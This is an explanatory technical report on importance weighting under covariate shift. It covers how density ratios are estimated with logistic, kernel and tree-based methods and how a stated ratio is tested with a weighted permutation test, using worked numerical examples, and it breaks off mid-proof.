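# Testing a stated density ratio under covariate shift, and what wrong importance weights do

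## Density ratios, covariate shift and the three hypotheses to keep apart

A density ratio compares two probability distributions point by point. In machine learning, these are usually the distributions of the training data and of the data on which the model is later used, and the ratio measures how much more likely a given input is in use than in training. Statisticians correct for the mismatch by weighting each training point by this ratio, so that inputs that are rarer in training than in use count for more. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Two hospitals may treat patients of quite different ages and backgrounds while the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. Records from one hospital can then train a model for the other, provided that the weights are right and that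 the symptoms really do mean the same thing in both places. These two conditions need separate tests.

Write $f$ for the density of the inputs in training and $g$ for their density in deployment. The density ratio is $r(x) = g(x)/f(x)$, also called the likelihood ratio or simply the importance, and its value at a training point is that point's importance weight. (Papers differ on which density goes on top, so anyone borrowing a formula should check.)

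This report uses one small example throughout. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In training they are uniform, with density $f(x) = 1$. In deployment they have density $g(x) = 2x$, so three quarters of them exceed 0.5, compared with half in training. The true ratio is $r(x) = g(x)/f(x) = 2x$, so a training point at 0.9 gets weight 1.8 and one at 0.1 gets weight 0.2.

### The weighting identity

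Take any function $h$ of the input whose average in deployment is of interest. Then

$$E_f[r(X)h(X)] = \int \frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,h(x)\,f(x)\,dx = \int h(x)\,g(x)\,dx = E_g[h(X)],$$

where $E_f$ and $E_g$ denote averages over training and deployment inputs. The training density cancels, and that is the whole proof. With $h(x) = x$ in the example, the left side is the average of $2x \cdot x$ under a uniform density, $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$. The right side is the deployment mean, $\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx$, again 2/3. The unweighted training mean is 1/2.

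The cancellation requires $f(x) > 0$ wherever $h(x)g(x)$ is nonzero. If the training inputs covered only the range from 0.5 to 1, a quarter of the deployment population would lie where there are no training points, and no choice of weights could correct for this.

Often people know the ratio only up to a constant: they can say that an input of 0.8 deserves four times the weight of an input of 0.2, but not what either weight is. The remedy is to divide by the average weight. For any constant $c > 0$,

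$$\frac{E_f[c\,r(X)h(X)]}{E_f[c\,r(X)]} = E_g[h(X)],$$

because $c$ cancels and $E_f[r(X)] = \int g(x)\,dx = 1$. In a sample this means dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of points. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on importance sampling, points out that this version has a slightly stricter condition: $f$ must be positive wherever $g$ is, even where $h$ is zero, since the denominator has to pick up the whole of $g$.

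The two versions agree in the limit but not in a finite sample. Suppose the training inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With weights $2x$, the weighted sum of the inputs is 2.2. Dividing by 3 gives 0.73, and dividing by the total weight of 3.2 gives 0.69. The second figure would be the same with weights $x$ or $200x$.

The identity does not limit the size of the weights. If the training inputs are uniform and the deployment density is $-\log x$, an example from Liu and colleagues, the ratio grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. The identity still holds for the population, but in a sample a few points near 0 may carry much of the total weight.

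### Covariate shift

Now let $y$ be an outcome to predict, such as a diagnosis, a price or a label. *Covariate shift* means that the distribution of the inputs changes between training and deployment while the distribution of $y$ given the input stays the same. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008), Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues credit the definition to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. They list spam filtering, robot control and brain-computer interfaces among the fields where such a shift is plausible.

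Under covariate shift a single conditional density $p(y \mid x)$ serves both populations. The joint densities of input and outcome are then $f(x,y) = f(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and $g(x,y) = g(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and dividing gives

$$\frac{g(x,y)}{f(x,y)} = \frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = r(x).$$

If the conditional densities of $y$ given $x$ are equal, the joint ratio depends on $x$ alone. The converse also holds. If $g(x,y) = r(x)f(x,y)$ for some function $r$, integrating over $y$ gives $g(x) = r(x)f(x)$, and dividing the first equation by the second shows that the conditional densities are equal.

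Because the conditional distribution of outcomes given inputs is unchanged, weights computed from inputs can correct quantities that involve outcomes, above all a model's expected loss. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) prove this line by line in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. They cancel the training density as above, then replace the training outcome at each input with a deployment outcome at the same input. Only the unchanged conditional distribution justifies that replacement. The argument works for any loss function and any model.

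In the example, suppose that the training outcome is 1 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise, so half of all training outcomes are 1. Weighting by $2x$ gives an estimate of 2/3 for the rate of 1s in deployment, which is correct if the outcome still depends on $x$ in the same way. Now suppose that in deployment the outcome is 1 with probability $1-x$ instead. The true rate is then 1/3, but the weighted estimate is still 2/3, even though the weights are still the correct density ratio for the inputs. The joint density ratio is no longer $2x$; it is $2(1-x)$ for outcomes of 1 and $2x^2/(1-x)$ for outcomes of 0, but nobody can detect this change from the inputs alone.

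### Three hypotheses

A *stated ratio* is a function $r$ that someone proposes as the density ratio and fixes before looking at the test data. Whether $r$ is correct is one of three questions that people easily confuse.

| Hypothesis | In symbols | Data a test needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal populations | $f = g$ | Unlabelled inputs from both populations | False |
| Correct stated ratio | $g \propto r f$ | Unlabelled inputs from both populations, and the function $r$ | True for $r = 2x$ or $r = x$, false for $r = x^2$ |
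| Unchanged outcome | $f(y \mid x) = g(y \mid x)$ | Inputs with their outcomes from both populations | Not settled by $f$ and $g$ |

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts*, built a test of $g \propto r f$, meaning that $g$ equals $r f$ up to a constant factor. They distinguish it from work that estimates a ratio to decide whether $f = g$. The two hypotheses coincide in one case, when $r$ is constant, because $g$ is then proportional to $f$ and both densities integrate to 1.

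For any other $r$, a test of equal populations is the wrong test. An analyst who states $r(x) = 2x$ and a colleague who states $r(x) = x^2$ both expect it to reject, so a rejection doesn't show which of them is right. The mean input at deployment is observable and does distinguish the two ratios. Weights of $x^2$ imply a deployment density of $3x^2$ and a mean input of 3/4, but the true mean is 2/3.

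Neither analyst needs outcomes to settle the matter. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues leave the available training outcomes out of their estimate of the ratio because outcomes are irrelevant to a ratio of input densities. This is useful in practice because a deployed model receives inputs immediately, while the true outcomes may arrive months later or not at all.

A check on the outcome, which statisticians call a conditional two-sample test, needs observed outcomes as well as inputs. For instance, the procedure in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) takes pairs of input and outcome from both populations. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) use the equivalence derived above to turn the problem into a comparison of joint densities (their ratio has the first population's density in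 the numerator). In the notation here, the distribution of the outcome given the input is unchanged exactly when $g(x,y) = r(x)f(x,y)$, where $r$ is the true input ratio. They also prove that the problem is intrinsically harder than comparing two populations outright, and that it requires extra assumptions when the inputs are continuous.

That equation has the same form as the hypothesis that the stated ratio is correct, with pairs $(x,y)$ in place of inputs, so Bordino and Berrett run their test on pairs. If the stated ratio is not known to be correct, a rejection on pairs may mean that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs has changed, or that the ratio was wrong for the inputs. Testing the same ratio on the inputs alone helps to tell the two apart.

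### P-values, permutation tests and the MMD

A statistical test starts from a hypothesis, called the *null hypothesis*, and a *test statistic*, a number computed from the data that tends to be large when the hypothesis is false. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a *type I error*. If the hypothesis is true, an analyst who rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 will make this error at most 5% of the time. The *power* of the test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis.

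Power depends on how the hypothesis fails and on how much data there is. Suppose we know that $f$ is uniform, observe one deployment input, and reject $f = g$ if it exceeds 0.95. The type I error rate is 5%, and the power against the example's $g$ is $1 - 0.95^2$, a little under 10%. With 100 deployment inputs, a test based on their mean has power close to 1 at the same type I error rate.

No test has power against every alternative at a fixed sample size. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows this with an example in which $g$ is the uniform distribution over 10,000 points drawn from $f$. The two distributions are clearly different, but 100 draws from $g$ contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and a set of draws without repeats is indistinguishable from 100 fresh draws from $f$.

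Most tests require knowing how the statistic behaves when the hypothesis is true. In a permutation test, the analyst learns this by pooling the two samples, shuffling the "training" and "deployment" labels, recomputing the statistic, and repeating. This relies on the pooled inputs being *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. They are exchangeable when $f = g$ and the observations are independent, because the label then carries no information about the value.

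Suppose the training inputs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the deployment inputs are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the statistic is the deployment mean minus the training mean. There are 20 ways to split six values into two labelled groups of three. The observed split gives the largest difference of all 20, so the p-value is 1/20, the smallest possible. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-value from $n$ values is always at least $1/n!$, because the original order is itself one of the permutations. Here the minimum is 1/20 rather than 1/720 because many orderings give the same split.

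With realistic samples nobody can list every permutation, so the analyst draws $H$ of them at random and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}}{1 + H}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, $p = 13/1000$. The added 1 counts the observed data alongside the shuffles. Without it, the p-value could be exactly zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) identifies as a mistake. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves a formula of this form valid whenever the permutations are exchangeable among themselves, which covers more cases than independent uniform shuffles.

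Uniform shuffling is unsuitable for testing a stated ratio that varies with $x$. Suppose one of the values 0.1 and 0.9 is a training input and the other is a deployment input. If $r(x) = 2x$ is right, the odds that 0.9 is the deployment input are 1.8 to 0.2, or nine to one. Uniform shuffling gives the two assignments equal probability, so a test based on it would reject a correct ratio far too often in larger samples. Bordino and Berrett correct this by drawing permutations with probabilities that depend on $r$.

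A difference in means misses differences in shape between distributions that share a mean. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is more sensitive. It uses a *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. With $X, X'$ drawn independently from $f$ and $Z, Z'$ from $g$, the squared MMD is $E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Z,Z')] - 2E[k(X,Z)]$, the sum of the average similarities within each population minus twice the average similarity between them. Equivalently, as Gretton and colleagues define it, the MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages in the two populations, over a class of functions that the kernel determines. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are equal. The product kernel $k(x,x')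 = xx'$ compares only means, so it misses other differences; in the running example it gives a squared MMD of $(1/2 - 2/3)^2 = 1/36$.

### Where a stated ratio comes from

Sometimes the sampling design determines the ratio. If a survey samples rural households at three times the urban rate, and the data are used to train a model for the whole country, each urban record should carry three times the weight of a rural one. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the training inputs, can also supply a known $f$.

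A selection rule works in a similar way. Suppose a clinic scores its patients from 0 to 1, the scores are uniform, and it refers each patient to a specialist with probability equal to the score. Training a model on all the clinic's patients and using it on the referred ones gives the running example. Here $g$ is proportional to $x f(x)$, so $r(x) = x$ up to a constant, and we don't need to know the overall referral rate. More generally, if both samples come from one population through selection weights $w_1(x)$ for training and $w_2(x)$ for deployment, the ratio is proportional to $w_2(x)/w_1(x)$. The clinic may not follow its stated rule in practice, which is one good reason to test the ratio.

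Assuming a parametric family for the inputs also gives a density ratio, which is only as accurate as that assumption. Owen tabulates several such ratios. If the inputs are normal with variance 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1, then $r(x) = \exp(x - 1/2)$. If they are Poisson counts whose mean rises from 2 to 3, then $r(x)$ is proportional to $1.5^x$.

When the stated ratio does not come from a design, rule or family, it is an earlier fit. Someone estimated it from samples of both populations, froze it, and now proposes to use it on new data. Liu and colleagues treat an unknown ratio, estimated from unlabelled inputs, as the typical case in practice.

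## Estimating the ratio with logistic and kernel logistic regression

A standard way to estimate an unknown ratio is to train a *domain classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that an input came from deployment rather than training. The analyst pools the two sets of inputs, labels the deployment inputs 1 and the training inputs 0, and fits the classifier to these labels. Bayes' rule then turns its probabilities into a density ratio.

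### From odds to a ratio

Suppose the pool holds $n_f$ training inputs and $n_g$ deployment inputs. Pick one at random and let $D$ be its label. Before anyone looks at the input, the probability that $D = 1$ is $n_g/(n_f+n_g)$. By Bayes' rule, after seeing that the input is $x$,

$$P(D=1 \mid x) = \frac{n_g\,g(x)}{n_f\,f(x) + n_g\,g(x)}.$$

The probability that $D = 0$ has the same denominator and $n_f f(x)$ on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds, $n_g g(x)/(n_f f(x))$, and therefore

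$$r(x) = \frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = \frac{n_f}{n_g}\cdot\frac{P(D=1\mid x)}{P(D=0\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the running example has 1,000 training inputs and 250 deployment inputs. At $x = 0.9$ the true ratio is 1.8, so the odds that an input comes from deployment are 1.8/4 = 0.45, and the classifier should return a probability of 0.31. Multiplying the odds by 1,000/250 recovers 1.8. An analyst who forgets this factor gets weights that are all four times too small, but the error cancels if the next step divides by the total weight.

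It is easy to invert the ratio by mistake. In the appendix to their paper, Lee and colleagues label the second population 1 and want the first population's density in the numerator, but their formula uses the odds of the second population. With those labels, it gives the inverse of the intended ratio, apart from the sample-size factor. A quick check is that the estimated weights should average about 1 over the training inputs, because $E_f[r(X)] = 1$.

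The classifier also has to return accurate probabilities, not just rank the inputs well. Suppose the true probability at some input is 0.90 and the classifier returns 0.95. This error would change hardly any classifications, but with equal sample sizes the estimated ratio would be 19 instead of 9.

### Linear logistic regression

*Linear logistic regression* (LLR) is a domain classifier whose log-odds are linear in a list of features $\phi(x)$ that the analyst chooses:

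$$P(D=1\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a-b^\top\phi(x))}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the ratio gives

$$\hat r(x) = \exp\big(\alpha + b^\top\phi(x)\big), \qquad \alpha = a + \log(n_f/n_g),$$

so the correction for sample size changes only the intercept. The analyst fits $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood. This is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

Statisticians also call this the density ratio model. It describes only how $f$ and $g$ differ, so its only assumption is the choice of features. Fokianos and Kaimi (2006), in *On the effect of misspecifying the density ratio model*, work through several textbook families that show which features to use. If both populations are normal with the same variance, the log-ratio is linear in $x$. If the variances differ, it needs $x$ and $x^2$. For two lognormal populations with the same spread on the log scale, or two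 gamma populations with the same scale parameter, the right feature is $\log x$.

With real data, the family is unknown. McVittie and Zhang (2025), in *Density ratio model for multiple types of survival data with empirical likelihood*, suggest using $x$ and $x^2$ for data that look roughly normal, and $x$ and $\log x$ for data that look gamma-distributed. They also suggest the option of starting with a larger set of simple functions and pruning it with a criterion such as Akaike's.

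In the running example, $\log r(x) = \log 2 + \log x$, so LLR with the single feature $\log x$ can represent the ratio exactly, with intercept $\log 2$ and slope 1. Someone who knew that a clinic refers patients in proportion to their score might think of this feature, but anyone else would probably use $x$.

### The limiting ratio when the features are wrong

A ratio model is *misspecified* if no choice of its coefficients gives the true ratio. LLR in $x$ is misspecified in the running example because no straight line matches $\log 2x$, which tends to minus infinity at 0. As the samples grow, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to some ratio, called the *limiting ratio*.

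To find it, use the conditions that hold at the maximum of the likelihood. For each feature, and for the constant, add up the feature times the fitted probability over the whole pool. The total has to equal the sum of that feature over the deployment inputs alone. With equal samples, the pooled inputs have density $(f+g)/2 = (1+2x)/2$. In the limit the two conditions become

$$\int_0^1 (1+2x)\,s(x)\,dx = 1, \qquad \int_0^1 x(1+2x)\,s(x)\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

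where $s(x)$ is the fitted probability. Solving them numerically gives a limiting ratio of about $0.2555\,e^{2.328x}$.

| Input $x$ | True ratio $2x$ | Limiting ratio of LLR in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.62 |

The weights are too large below about 0.2 and above about 0.78, and too small in between. The error is 31% at the top of the range. More data would not remove these errors, since an analyst with ten million inputs would get the same values as the right-hand column to two decimals.

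The limiting ratio isn't even a fixed property of the two populations. Cheng and Chu, in *Semiparametric density estimation under a two-sample density ratio model*, write the general condition for it. In the notation here, with $\rho$ for the share of training inputs in the pool and $r^*$ for the limiting ratio, it is

$$\int \begin{pmatrix}1\\ \phi(x)\end{pmatrix}\frac{g(x)-f(x)\,r^*(x)}{\rho+(1-\rho)\,r^*(x)}\,dx = 0.$$

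The value of $\rho$ is irrelevant if the features are right, because the numerator can then be zero at every $x$. Otherwise, positive and negative errors have to cancel, and $\rho$ affects how much each of them counts. If training inputs vastly outnumber deployment inputs, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the denominator is nearly constant. The condition then reduces to choosing the log-linear ratio that integrates to 1 and reproduces the deployment mean of 2/3. In the running example that ratio is about $0.284\,e^{2.149x}$, which is 2.43 at $x = 1$ instead of 2.62. So two teams that sample the same populations in different proportions can converge on different ratios. A team can check for this in its own data by discarding part of one sample at random and refitting. If the slope moves by more than sampling noise, that is a sign of the wrong features.

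LLR can also miss a shift completely. Suppose the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The true ratio is $\sqrt{3}\,e^{-x^2}$, which is 1.73 at $x = 0$ and only 0.03 at $x = 2$, so the correct weights are close to zero for training points in the tails. But LLR in $x$ alone compares only the means, which are equal. A slope of zero and a ratio of 1 satisfy the condition above exactly, whatever the sample sizes, so every training point gets the same weight. Adding $x^2$ as a feature makes the model exact, since $\log r(x) = \tfrac12\log 3 - x^2$. The example belongs to a family that Cheng and Chu use to show that their goodness-of-fit test detects a missing squared term given enough data.

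### How much harm a wrong form does

Fokianos and Kaimi used simulations to measure the effect of choosing the wrong feature. In one of their set-ups, both populations are lognormal and the true log-ratio is a constant plus $0.5\log x$. They fitted LLR with the Box–Cox feature $(x^\lambda-1)/\lambda$, which approaches $\log x$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and is $x$ shifted by a constant at $\lambda = 1$. With 100 points in each sample, the estimated slope averaged 0.514 over 1,000 simulations with $\log x$ and 0.118 with $x$.

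Part of that gap comes from the change of units, because a slope per unit of $x$ is not an estimate of a slope per unit of $\log x$. But increasing the total sample from 70 points to 200 cut the average error with $\log x$ from 0.026 to 0.014, while the discrepancy with $x$ rose from 0.348 to 0.382. Using $x$ also weakened the test of whether the slope is zero, which amounts to a test of equal populations and doesn't depend on units. With 100 points per sample, the test had 95% power with $\log x$ and 76% with $x$. A transformation close to the log, with $\lambda = 0.2$, still gave 94% power.

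Their approximation for small mistakes in $\lambda$ explains the pattern. The bias is proportional to both the true slope and the distance between the chosen $\lambda$ and the right one. If the populations are equal, the slope is zero, so a wrong feature does not bias the estimate. Every LLR with an intercept can represent the constant ratio in this case.

An analyst can also estimate $\lambda$ by fitting the model for a range of values and keeping the one with the highest likelihood, but the estimate may be too imprecise to identify a single transformation. Fokianos and Kaimi tried this on the wages of 245 women and 289 men in a US survey and got a 95% interval from −0.50 to 1.18, which includes the values of $\lambda$ for the logarithm, the square root and the untransformed wage.

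Cheng and Chu partly answer whether a slightly wrong LLR is still worth using, though they use the fitted ratio for a different purpose. They estimate the density of one sample by borrowing points from the other, reweighted by the ratio. They fitted LLR in $x$ when the true log-ratio also had a term $c\,x^2$. With 50 points per sample and the best possible smoothing, the ordinary estimate, which borrows nothing, had an average squared error of 16.8 (all errors in thousandths). Borrowing reduced this to about 13 when $c = 0$. At $c = 0.5$ the error was 17.5 to 18.3, slightly worse than not borrowing, and at $c = 1$ it was 24 to 29. The error also depended on the sign of $c$. At $c = -1$ it was only about 9, even though the model was just as wrong as at $c = 1$.

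Increasing the second sample from 50 to 200 points reduced the error from 13 to about 10 with the right model. But with $c = 1$ the error rose to between 35 and 40, because the estimate relied more heavily on points with the wrong weights.

### Kernel logistic regression

*Kernel logistic regression* (KLR) avoids the choice of features by letting the log-odds bend wherever the data call for it. It places a kernel function on each of the $n$ pooled inputs and adds them up:

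$$\theta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,k(x,x_j), \qquad k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

There are as many kernel coefficients as data points, so maximum likelihood alone would chase noise. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\theta(x_i)}\big)-d_i\,\theta(x_i)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

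where $d_i$ is the label of input $i$. The sum is the ordinary logistic loss. The squared norm, which is $\sum_{j,l}\beta_j\beta_l\,k(x_j,x_l)$ if the intercept goes unpenalised, is larger for functions that are steep or wiggly. The estimated ratio is again $(n_f/n_g)\,e^{\theta(x)}$.

With a small bandwidth $\sigma$, the fitted ratio can have a separate bump at every cluster of points, while with a large one it can vary only slowly. Increasing the penalty $\lambda$ (unrelated to the Box–Cox $\lambda$) shrinks $\theta$ towards the constant $\beta_0$ and the ratio towards 1, so a heavily penalised KLR misses the shift, as LLR does in the equal-mean case.

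This is an ordinary classification problem, so cross-validation can choose both settings, an advantage that Sugiyama and colleagues point out. The analyst fits the classifier on part of the pool with each candidate pair of settings and keeps the pair that best predicts the labels of the rest. Lee and colleagues instead fix $\sigma^2 = 200$, a value from earlier work, and $\lambda = 0.0005$ throughout their simulations.

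The effect of those numbers depends on the data. After each covariate has been scaled to variance 1, the squared distance between two random points in $p$ dimensions averages $2p$. With 81 covariates this average is 162, and a typical pair of points has a kernel value of about 0.44. With 6 covariates the average is 12, and the typical kernel value is 0.94. In the running example no two inputs are more than 1 apart, so every kernel value lies between 0.995 and 1.

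KLR can still fit a slope there, but curvature adds much more to the objective. Expanding the kernel in powers of $x$ shows that a linear term in $\theta$ with coefficient 2.33 adds about 0.14, a quadratic term with coefficient 1 adds about 5, and a cubic one about 1,500. With a thousand points, a better curve would reduce the loss by only a few units. With a few hundred, KLR at these settings would therefore stay close to the straight line that LLR fits and have most of the same error.

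This error, by contrast, shrinks. The loss is a sum over data points, so it grows with the sample while the penalty stays fixed, and eventually the penalty is too weak to stop the fit from curving as the data require. A Gaussian kernel of any fixed bandwidth can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, so the wrong bandwidth slows KLR's convergence but doesn't limit its eventual accuracy. If the software minimises the *average* loss instead, the penalty from a fixed $\lambda$ keeps its relative weight, and the fit stays too smooth however much data there is. Two programs with the same nominal settings can therefore differ in whether this error shrinks.

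Unbounded ratios are harder for KLR to fit. Since $k(x,x) = 1$, the kernel part of $\theta$ is at most its norm in absolute value, and the penalty limits that norm. KLR's estimate of the ratio therefore has an upper bound and a positive lower bound, so in the running example it can't give a weight of exactly zero at $x = 0$. LLR with the right features has no such bounds. For normal inputs whose mean moves from 0 to 1, the ratio $\exp(x-1/2)$ is unbounded, and LLR in $x$ fits it exactly.

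Liu and colleagues deal with the same problem in kernel methods that model the ratio itself. They first estimate the *relative* density ratio,

$$\frac{g(x)}{(1-a)f(x)+a\,g(x)},$$

which compares deployment with a mixture of the two populations and never exceeds $1/a$. They cap the estimate just below that bound and convert it back to an ordinary ratio, and they let the cap rise as the sample grows.

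If $a$ is the share of deployment inputs in the pool, then $a$ times the relative ratio is exactly $P(D=1\mid x)$, the probability that the domain classifier estimates. This probability is bounded, but converting it into odds magnifies small errors near 1. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 means a ratio of 99 and 0.999 means a ratio of 999, and few samples are large enough to tell those probabilities apart.

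### Methods that skip the classifier

Several methods fit the ratio directly. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), introduced by Sugiyama and colleagues, writes $\hat r$ as a sum of kernels with non-negative coefficients. It maximises the average of $\log\hat r$ over the deployment inputs, subject to $\hat r$ averaging 1 over the training inputs. In a demonstration with one-dimensional normal inputs, a small kernel width made the estimated ratio fluctuate wildly and a large one flattened it, but cross-validation on the deployment inputs selected a good width in between. If the true ratio lies outside the model, KLIEP too converges to a limiting ratio, the one in the model nearest to the true ratio in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) uses the same sum of kernels but minimises the squared error of the ratio plus a penalty,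 which has a closed-form solution. Kernel mean matching chooses weights on the training points that bring their weighted distribution as close as possible to the deployment inputs in MMD. Cross-validation is awkward because the method gives weights only at those points, not a function.

### How the estimators compare

The most direct recent comparison of LLR with KLR is in the 2026 version of Lee and colleagues' paper. They treated two real datasets as complete populations and drew one sample uniformly and the other with probability proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2)$, where $x_1$ is the first covariate. As in the equal-mean example, the log-ratio contains a squared term, which LLR in the raw covariates does not include.

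On a dataset of diamonds with six covariates, both methods nonetheless had low error, and the gap between them narrowed as the sample grew from 200 to 2,000. One possible reason is that the covariates included each diamond's weight as well as its dimensions. Weight rises roughly with the cube of size, so a linear combination of weight and dimensions can be nonlinear in size. On a dataset of superconductors with 81 covariates, LLR's error was orders of magnitude larger than KLR's, especially in small samples, and tests that used the LLR ratio rejected true hypotheses too often.

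The missing square does not explain all of this, because LLR's error on the superconductors fell as the samples grew, which an error in the limiting ratio would not do. LLR was also fitted with no penalty on its 82 coefficients, often to only a few hundred points, while KLR had a penalty to stabilise it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the wrong form from that of the missing penalty, and a penalised LLR with squared features might have done much better.

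Decision trees now compete with both. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, compared five estimators on ten tasks built from public datasets, repeating each task 20 times and giving every method 48 candidate settings. They scored a ratio on held-out inputs by

$$\tfrac12 E_g\big[\hat r(X)^{-1/2}\big]+\tfrac12 E_f\big[\hat r(X)^{1/2}\big],$$

which the true ratio minimises. Their own method, a sum of small trees trained to minimise this score, averaged 0.511. The same trees trained as a logistic domain classifier averaged 0.521, KLR 0.750, uLSIF 0.994 and KLIEP 0.999.

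A ratio of 1 everywhere scores exactly 1, so uLSIF and KLIEP were on average barely better than no weights. In the running example, the true ratio $2x$ scores 0.943 and LLR's limiting ratio scores 0.952, so by this measure LLR achieves about 84% of the possible improvement even though its limiting ratio is wrong.

The ranking needs some qualification because it uses the score that the winning method minimises in training. Liu and Guo also used this score to choose the settings of all five methods, and they allowed the kernel methods at most 50 centres. The two groups in each task are mostly opposite classes, such as the first and second halves of the alphabet in a set of letters, which can differ far more than training and deployment populations usually do. The narrow gap between the two kinds of tree suggests that the classifier's flexibility mattered more than the choice of loss.

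Flexible methods need more data for their advantage to show. Liu and Guo prove a rate for log-ratios that are continuous but not especially smooth, under some conditions on the tails and on the progress of training. The excess of the score over its minimum falls like $N^{-2/(2+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of inputs per sample and $d$ is the number of covariates. At that rate, halving the excess takes about 2.8 times as much data with one covariate and 64 times as much with ten. A correctly specified LLR needs only twice as much in either case, while the excess of a misspecified one levels off above zero.

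Anyone with a few held-out inputs from both populations can compute the same score for their own ratio. A value clearly below 1 shows that the weights are better than no weighting, but not that they are correct, because the lowest attainable score depends on the unknown densities.

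## Testing a stated ratio by weighted permutation

The test of a stated ratio that Bordino and Berrett built is called the density ratio permutation test (DRPT). It has four steps:

1. Fix the stated ratio $r$, a test statistic $T$ and the number of copies $H$.
2. Pool the $n_f$ training inputs and the $n_g$ deployment inputs.
3. Draw $H$ random reshufflings of the pool into groups of the original sizes, with probabilities that depend on $r$.
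4. Compute $T$ on the real data and on each reshuffled copy, and calculate the p-value with the same formula as for uniform shuffles.

An ordinary permutation test differs only in the third step, where it makes every reshuffling equally likely.

### Why ordinary shuffling fails

When $r$ varies, uniform shuffling rejects correct ratios too often. In the running example, with 250 inputs in each group and the correct ratio $r(x) = 2x$, the deployment mean exceeds the training mean by about 2/3 − 1/2, or 0.167. Uniform shuffling mixes the two groups completely, so in the shuffled copies this difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The real difference is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, so the test would reject the correct ratio almost every time.

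Testing the stated ratio requires copies of the data generated under $g \propto r f$ rather than under $f = g$.

### The sampling law

Suppose that $g = c\,r f$ for some constant $c$. Take the pooled values $z_1, \dots, z_N$, where $N = n_f + n_g$, and let $B$ be the set of points placed in the deployment group. The density of the data under this placement is

$$\prod_{i \notin B} f(z_i)\prod_{i \in B} g(z_i) = c^{\,n_g}\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i)\,\prod_{i \in B} r(z_i).$$

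The first two factors on the right are the same for every placement, because they involve only the size of the deployment group and the whole pool. Only the last factor depends on $B$. Given the pooled values, therefore,

$$P(B \mid z_1,\dots,z_N) = \frac{\prod_{i \in B} r(z_i)}{\sum_{B'}\prod_{i \in B'} r(z_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all sets $B'$ of $n_g$ points. This is the DRPT's sampling law: a reshuffling has probability proportional to the product of $r$ over the points that it places in deployment. The analyst doesn't need to know $f$, $g$ or $c$. Multiplying $r$ by a constant multiplies every product by the same amount, so $r(x) = x$ and $r(x) = 2x$ give the same test. If $r$ is constant, all placements are equally likely and the ordinary permutation test returns.

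In the earlier six-point example, the training inputs were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the deployment inputs were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and uniform shuffling gave a p-value of 1/20 for the difference in means. With $r(x) = x$, the real split has weight $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.432$. The weights of all 20 splits add up to 2.859, so the real split has probability 0.432/2.859 = 0.15, which is now the p-value. Finding the three largest inputs in deployment is good evidence against equal populations, but it is unremarkable if larger inputs are supposed to be more common there.

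The same law also produces useful copies when the stated ratio is wrong. Suppose an analyst states $r(x) = x^2$ in the running example and has large samples of equal size. Each copy divides the pooled data between training and deployment as $x^2$ would require. The copies have deployment means of about 0.71 and training means of about 0.45, while the real data have means of 0.67 and 0.50. With 250 inputs per group, the real difference in means would be more than five standard deviations smaller than the copies' typical difference, which is enough to reject $x^2$.

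### Why the p-value is valid

In the proof, we condition on the pooled values without their group labels. If $g \propto r f$, the derivation above shows that the real split is a draw from the sampling law, given those values. The analyst draws $H$ copies independently from the same law. Given the pooled values, the real split and the copies are therefore $H + 1$ independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable.

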